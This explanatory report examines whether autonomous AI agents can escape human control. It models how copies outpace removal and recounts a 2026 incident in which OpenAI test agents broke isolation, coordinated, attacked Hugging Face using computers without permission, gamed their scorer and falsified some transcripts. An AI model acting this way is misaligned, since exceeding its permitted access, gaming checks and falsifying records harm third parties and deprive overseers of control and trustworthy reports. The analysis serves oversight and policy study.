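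Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes of an economy where machines can produce either goods for humans or more machines. In this model, if buyers can't reliably tell ordinary machines from "mutants" that mostly copy themselves, the mutants take over and human consumption falls to zero. The model is extreme, but it gives a reason to identify agents even if identification never helps them make sales.

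Qu and colleagues argue that central control limits how common self-sovereign agents are but does not eliminate them, because an agent can spread across providers and countries and hold money without a bank. They also doubt that liability would deter people who release agents anonymously or out of ideology. Their argument is convincing as a case that some people could run such agents, since no system of checks catches everyone.

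The claim is weaker for agents that must support themselves. Every blocked account and hired identity adds to an agent's costs, and if those costs exceed its income in every market it can reach, it stops running even if nobody has found it. Strict checks could therefore eliminate honest self-supporting agents while leaving those that steal or have a wealthy backer. Fraudulent agents also have an advantage over law-abiding ones because they can pass many checks with stolen documents.

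## What each outcome means for human oversight

If centralised services outcompete autonomous agents, the operators of those services will be able to observe, correct and stop most AI work. If the agents survive, there will be some AI work for which nobody can do all three. How much this matters depends on how well operators use their control and how much damage an agent can do before somebody stops it.

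| Arrangement | Who can observe the agent | Who can correct it | What can defeat a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-controlled central service | The company, from records of requests, answers and actions | The company, by retraining or replacing the model | Staff who don't notice a problem or decide not to act |
| Autonomous agent that buys hosted inference | The inference company, which receives the agent's text | The inference company can change the model but not the agent's instructions or memory | A rival supplier that accepts the agent |
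| Autonomous agent that carries its own weights | Each host, which may see only network traffic and payments | Nobody reliably, once the agent is running | New copies that start faster than hosts remove old ones |

### Central services and the attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face tested a central operator's powers. OpenAI reported in August that the attack grew out of routine tests of its models' hacking ability. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on isolation to keep the agents off the internet.

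The isolation failed when about 1,200 agents discovered a way to message each other, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

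Many of these agents had tasks they could not complete as intended, so they looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their assignment but joined it because they thought it would help the group.

None of the agents paid for its computing. They used, without permission, computers belonging to Hugging Face and to a customer of a cloud company. Their models ran on OpenAI's machines, so OpenAI could stop every agent by stopping its tests, but it did not do so until a week after the attack ended.

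| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags activity in an earlier run of the test. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal system, rebuilds it and resumes its hacking tests. |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face. |
| 12 July | Many of the agents stop at once, including the main coordinators. METR could not establish why. |
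| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack. It stops the tests. |
| 23 July | Staff report that all work using this family of research models has stopped and that the weights are locked. |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds another version from the same family still running and shuts it down. |

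Central hosting made the final shutdown possible. OpenAI could halt the tests, lock up the weights and stop further training, and no copy of the model was earning money to pay for a server elsewhere. If the agents had copied their weights to a hundred other hosts, OpenAI would have had to ask each host for help.

But central hosting didn't prevent the loss of control. OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any time, yet 23 days passed between the first alert and the shutdown. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. The agents needed less than 13 hours to get from their first foothold at Hugging Face to administrator access across several groups of machines.

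The discovery on 29 July also shows that a company can lose track of its own models. An operator can switch off only the models it knows are running, and a large laboratory may have different teams using many versions of a model.

Central hosting helped most with working out what had happened. OpenAI gave METR about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' actions and reasoning. There might be no such records for agents scattered across unrelated hosts. The transcripts weren't fully reliable, though, because in about 7% of them agents had falsified the record of some of their actions, apparently as small tests of whether they could fool the scorer.

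The transcripts were also far too long for people to read, so METR and Redwood's investigators used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits to have AI agents analyse them. The agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR found no sign that the agents had lied but couldn't rule it out. Even people with full access to a central operator's records already depend on AI to interpret them.

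Operators can correct a model through training, but training can also create the fault. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that some tasks had rewarded cheating, which became more common as training went on. The company says it now trains its models against this behaviour. It also has AI monitors read agents' reasoning, aiming to alert staff within 30 minutes. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that claim after studying the attack in detail.

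The incident is weaker evidence about the services that customers buy. OpenAI's products include safeguards that the tests lacked. In the company's preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack computer systems fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. But laboratories often run their most capable models internally first, so weaker controls there can matter more than strong ones on the finished product. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and suggests it could be the last such warning.

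### Agents that buy hosted inference

An agent that buys hosted inference has to send the model its instructions, relevant notes and current work. The inference company can therefore see much of what the agent does, unless it has promised its customers not to look. It can also change the agent's behaviour by changing the model. If it trains the model to refuse to write fraudulent emails, fraud becomes harder for every agent using that model. But the company can't edit the files on the agent's own server, and the agent can take a refused request to another supplier.

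A supplier has to recognise autonomous agents before it can cut them off, and an agent with no owner may look much like one that a business has left to work overnight. Suppose a supplier has a million customers, of which 1,000 are ownerless agents, and its detector flags 90% of those agents and 1% of everyone else. The detector would flag 900 ownerless agents and 9,990 legitimate customers. If the supplier cut off every flagged account, it would lose about 11 legitimate customers for each ownerless agent it removed.

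These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever ownerless agents are rare. A supplier would do better to ask flagged customers for proof of identity, which is one reason registration would help.

Rival suppliers also have to refuse the agent. If nine out of ten companies turn it away, the tenth gains a paying customer. Companies can more easily agree to refuse it access to the strongest closed models, because few of them sell those models. Anyone with enough chips can supply the agent with an open-weight model.

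A partial boycott could still thin out the agents that live on honest sales, because it raises their costs much as identity checks do.

### When copies start faster than hosts remove them

An agent that runs on its own copy of the model weights has no inference supplier that could cut it off. To stop it, someone has to find the machine it runs on and get the host to shut it down, and copies on other machines keep running in the meantime. The agents persist as a group if new copies start faster than old ones stop.

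Suppose there are 100 copies, and each day the existing copies start new ones equal to 10% of their number. After *t* days, the number of copies is:

100 × (1 + 0.10 − removal rate)^*t*

| Days | Copies if hosts remove 8% a day | Copies if hosts remove 12% a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 | 181 | 55 |
| 100 | 724 | 13 |
| 365 | about 138,000 | fewer than one |

Whether the population multiplies or dies out depends on a difference of four percentage points. In practice, growth would slow well before the population reached 138,000 copies if the agents ran short of customers or chips. At 12%, even a successful campaign would take more than seven months to reduce 100 copies to one.

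Bankruptcies reduce the number of copies that hosts need to remove. If the population would otherwise grow by 10% a day, hosts need to remove more than 10% of the copies each day to shrink it, but only slightly more than 5% if another 5% go bankrupt. Competition from central services can therefore make enforcement much easier even if it doesn't drive out every agent. It also leaves the surviving agents with less money for new copies.

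If investigators can handle only a fixed number of cases, a delay can let an AI agent's copies multiply faster than investigators can remove them. Suppose the number of copies grows by 10% a day and investigators can remove 12 a day. They can shrink a population of 100, which adds 10 copies a day, but not one larger than 120. Left unchecked, a population of 100 would pass 120 in two days.

A small population of copies is more likely to die out by chance than a large one. In the standard model of births and deaths, copies start and stop independently. If the copying rate *b* is higher than the removal rate *d*, a population that begins with *n* copies dies out with probability (*d*/*b*)^*n*. If *b* is 10% and *d* is 8%, a single copy has an 80% chance of dying out eventually, ten copies have an 11% chance, and a hundred have almost none. Early action is therefore much more effective than the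 same effort later.

Assuming that copies fail independently probably overstates the agents' resilience, since copies may share a host, a wallet or a software fault. One discovery could then remove many of them at once. Spreading copies across hosts would reduce that risk but lose the savings from shared hardware.

Nobody has authority over all the hosts on which a self-copying population of agents may run. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that once such a population is loose, no party can enforce a complete shutdown. It adds that an organisation may believe it has retired its agents while copies keep running, and that others could still trace the copies' actions back to that organisation. The paper's framework is mainly for organisations that deploy agents, and it places this problem at the limit of what they can manage alone.

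### How close agents are to being unstoppable

In a survey announced in June by the University of Bern's CRYPTO group (2026), Allen and colleagues warn of "unstoppable autonomous agents" that would combine AI with cryptocurrency and with computing networks that no single party runs. Someone could build such an agent to do harm, but one built for a harmless purpose could also be dangerous, because training rewards often fail to capture exactly what developers want, and agents with very different goals may all find it useful to acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

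The survey treats this as a future danger and finds that models cannot yet copy themselves onto outside infrastructure. It leaves open how anyone could reliably detect and stop an agent on a network where nobody has authority to intervene.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) qualifies the survey's finding about copying. In a controlled test, models copied themselves to other machines when told to, but the researchers had deliberately made those machines vulnerable. Well-defended machines would be harder to break into, and a copy that reached one would still have to avoid removal. The survey's finding therefore seems right about agents persisting in the outside world, but people shouldn't rely on it for long.

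### Competition and the cost of human checks

A company that can oversee its agents may still choose not to. In the forum model, human checks make up 63% of the cost of a job, so a company that drops them can undercut one that keeps them. Competition would then favour central services that people own but barely supervise. In the model, however, clients leave after bad work, so the careless company loses future sales.

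This reply often seems too weak, given the model's figures. A company that charges $5,000 for a 40-hour job would spend $3,808 on it with human checks, making a profit of $1,192. With only an AI checker, each delivery would cost $1,003, and clients would accept and pay for about 82% of deliveries, so the average profit would be about $3,100 per delivery.

If a client leaves after rejecting one delivery, the company without human checks keeps that client for about 5.6 deliveries and earns about $17,200. The company with human checks must sell the same client 15 jobs to earn more. If competition lowers the price to $4,000, the company with checks must sell 66 jobs, because its profit per job falls to $192. The threat of losing clients gives companies the least reason to keep human checks when prices are low, which is when they are under the most pressure to cut costs.

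This calculation assumes that clients pay the same price for checked and unchecked work. Clients who knew which work was unchecked would pay less for it, and an unhappy client might warn others. Human checks are therefore more likely to last in a small profession where buyers talk to each other than in a large anonymous market.

Clients also punish only the failures that affect them. An agent that deceives a supplier or damages somebody else's computers may still deliver what its client ordered. Companies have the same reason to cut other parts of the alignment tax when the benefits go to outsiders. Laws and liability can make companies pay for that harm, but only if someone detects it and can trace it to them.

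A company may also keep human checks that no longer do much. If an AI service makes 10,000 decisions a day and its reviewer can examine 100, a person sees 1% of them. If decisions grow tenfold and the company doesn't add reviewers, the share falls to 0.1%. The company can still say that a person reviews its AI's work. Random checks of even 0.1% can reveal common faults, but they will usually miss rare and serious ones.

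### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their future without any AI escaping or seizing power. The economy, governments and culture serve human interests partly because they need human participation. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to people.

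A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' wages loses money when they strike, emigrate or stop cooperating. A government that gets most of its money from oil is less exposed to such pressure. If AI produced most of a country's wealth, its government might similarly come to depend on a few data centres rather than on its citizens' wages.

This outcome could happen even if no one wants it, because a company that keeps human managers may lose to one that lets AI make faster decisions, and a government that limits AI may fall behind a rival state. Kulveit and colleagues also expect losses of human influence in one area to spread to others. For example, if AI-run companies hold most of the wealth, they can pay for lobbying and media that weaken the rules meant to restrain them.

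People would still have votes, shares and legal rights, which are the best reasons to doubt the argument. A government elected by its citizens could tax AI companies and share the proceeds. AI could also help citizens understand policies and organise. Kulveit and colleagues answer that formal rights have so far rested on institutions that also needed people's work and cooperation, and that those rights might not survive if the institutions no longer needed them.

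The oil comparison is only partly reassuring. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and remained a democracy afterwards, which suggests that institutions can withstand the pressure if people build them early enough. It doesn't show that they would withstand the replacement of nearly all human labour, which no country has experienced.

The argument is largely theoretical, and its pace and extent are very uncertain. But it doesn't depend on ownerless agents being able to support themselves. Most people could lose influence even if every AI belonged to a company and did what the company wanted. If central services win because they are cheaper and more capable, this loss might even come sooner, since they would replace human work faster.

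### Control by companies and control by users

"Human-controlled" also does not specify which humans are in control. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar argue in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) that agents run by dominant technology companies would increase surveillance, make it harder for users to leave and strengthen the companies' market power. They propose "agent advocates" that users control and that act in users' interests.

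If a traveller asks a travel platform's agent to book a flight, it might recommend a ticket that costs $30 more because the airline pays the platform a $20 commission. The traveller's own agent would have no such reason to choose that ticket. Humans control both agents, so human control alone doesn't ensure that an agent works for the person using it.

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar call for three kinds of support:

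- public access to computing and to capable models that the platforms don't own;
- open standards for safety and for letting different agents and services work together;
- market rules that stop platforms from shutting out competing agents.

An agent advocate isn't economically autonomous, because a human directs it and can dismiss it. It could run on a laptop, a rented server or a large company's data centre. People who oppose the dominance of a few AI companies can therefore support the proposal and still want every agent to answer to someone.

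But the same measures could also help ownerless agents. Open models and cheap public computing would lower their costs, and a rule against excluding competitors' agents might make it harder for a platform to turn them away. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by protecting only agents with an identifiable user, although some people would lend their identities to ownerless agents.

Concentration also makes mistakes more likely to spread. Allen and colleagues observe that different AI models already tend to fail in similar ways, and ask whether markets for agents should encourage variety to prevent simultaneous failures. The Hugging Face attack is an example involving agents that mostly ran on the same model. According to METR, more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours beforehand quickly joined the attack. The agents also influenced each other,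 so a shared model can't be the whole explanation.

A central service could instead give the public some control over how its model behaves. In one project, with involvement from Anthropic, members of the public proposed and voted on principles for an AI model. The model trained on those principles showed less social bias than one trained on standard principles. Allen and colleagues report that AI companies have explored such methods but have not meaningfully adopted them. In their view, the companies have little incentive to give up control. Low turnout, changing opinions and disagreement over who should vote are also problems for public participation.

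Concentrated control improves safety but creates a serious political risk. A company that can stop a dangerous agent within minutes can also cut off a competitor or an unpopular customer. Outside auditors and a right of appeal could limit such misuse without preventing the company from stopping dangerous agents, provided that it can act in an emergency and justify itself afterwards.

### Harm from agents that cannot compete

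The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no market share or income, and OpenAI paid to run them. METR says that OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents in the tests, so the attackers were also a small minority. Their commercial importance would have been no guide to the damage they could do.

An agent's profit is a poor guide to the harm it causes. An agent that spends $100 on computing to steal $50 loses money, but its victim still loses $50 and may spend far more on repairs. An agent can also do lasting damage before it goes bankrupt.

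Bankruptcy may not even reduce the number of agents for long if people keep launching new ones. Suppose people release 1,000 agents a month, each with $600, and each agent spends $15 a day and never earns anything. Each will last 40 days, so about 1,300 will be running at any time. Although every agent goes bankrupt, their number will stay the same for as long as people keep paying for replacements.

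*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (Marino and Juels, 2025) argues that access to cryptocurrency and smart contracts gives agents new ways to cause harm. Cryptocurrency payments are hard to reverse, and an agent can open an account without identifying itself. Even a small balance may be enough for an agent to pay for a server, hire a person or start a fraudulent scheme.

Holding someone responsible may also be difficult. According to Allen and colleagues, US authorities have tended to use financial regulation against whoever operates a service rather than whoever first wrote its code. If an agent funds and runs a service with no human directing it, it is unclear whom they could pursue.

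Market share still matters because a large population of profitable agents could afford more copies, better models and more human help, and would be much harder to remove. Economic weakness limits how far harmful agents can spread, but not what each of them can do. Even one agent could cause enormous harm with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid.

Governments and companies would learn more by measuring control directly. They could count the agents that no single party can stop, compare the rate at which new copies start with the rate at which hosts remove them, and record what those agents can access. For central services, they could measure the time from an agent's first unauthorised action to its shutdown. OpenAI's agents regained internet access on 8 July, after the company had repaired its systems, and OpenAI stopped the tests 12 days later.
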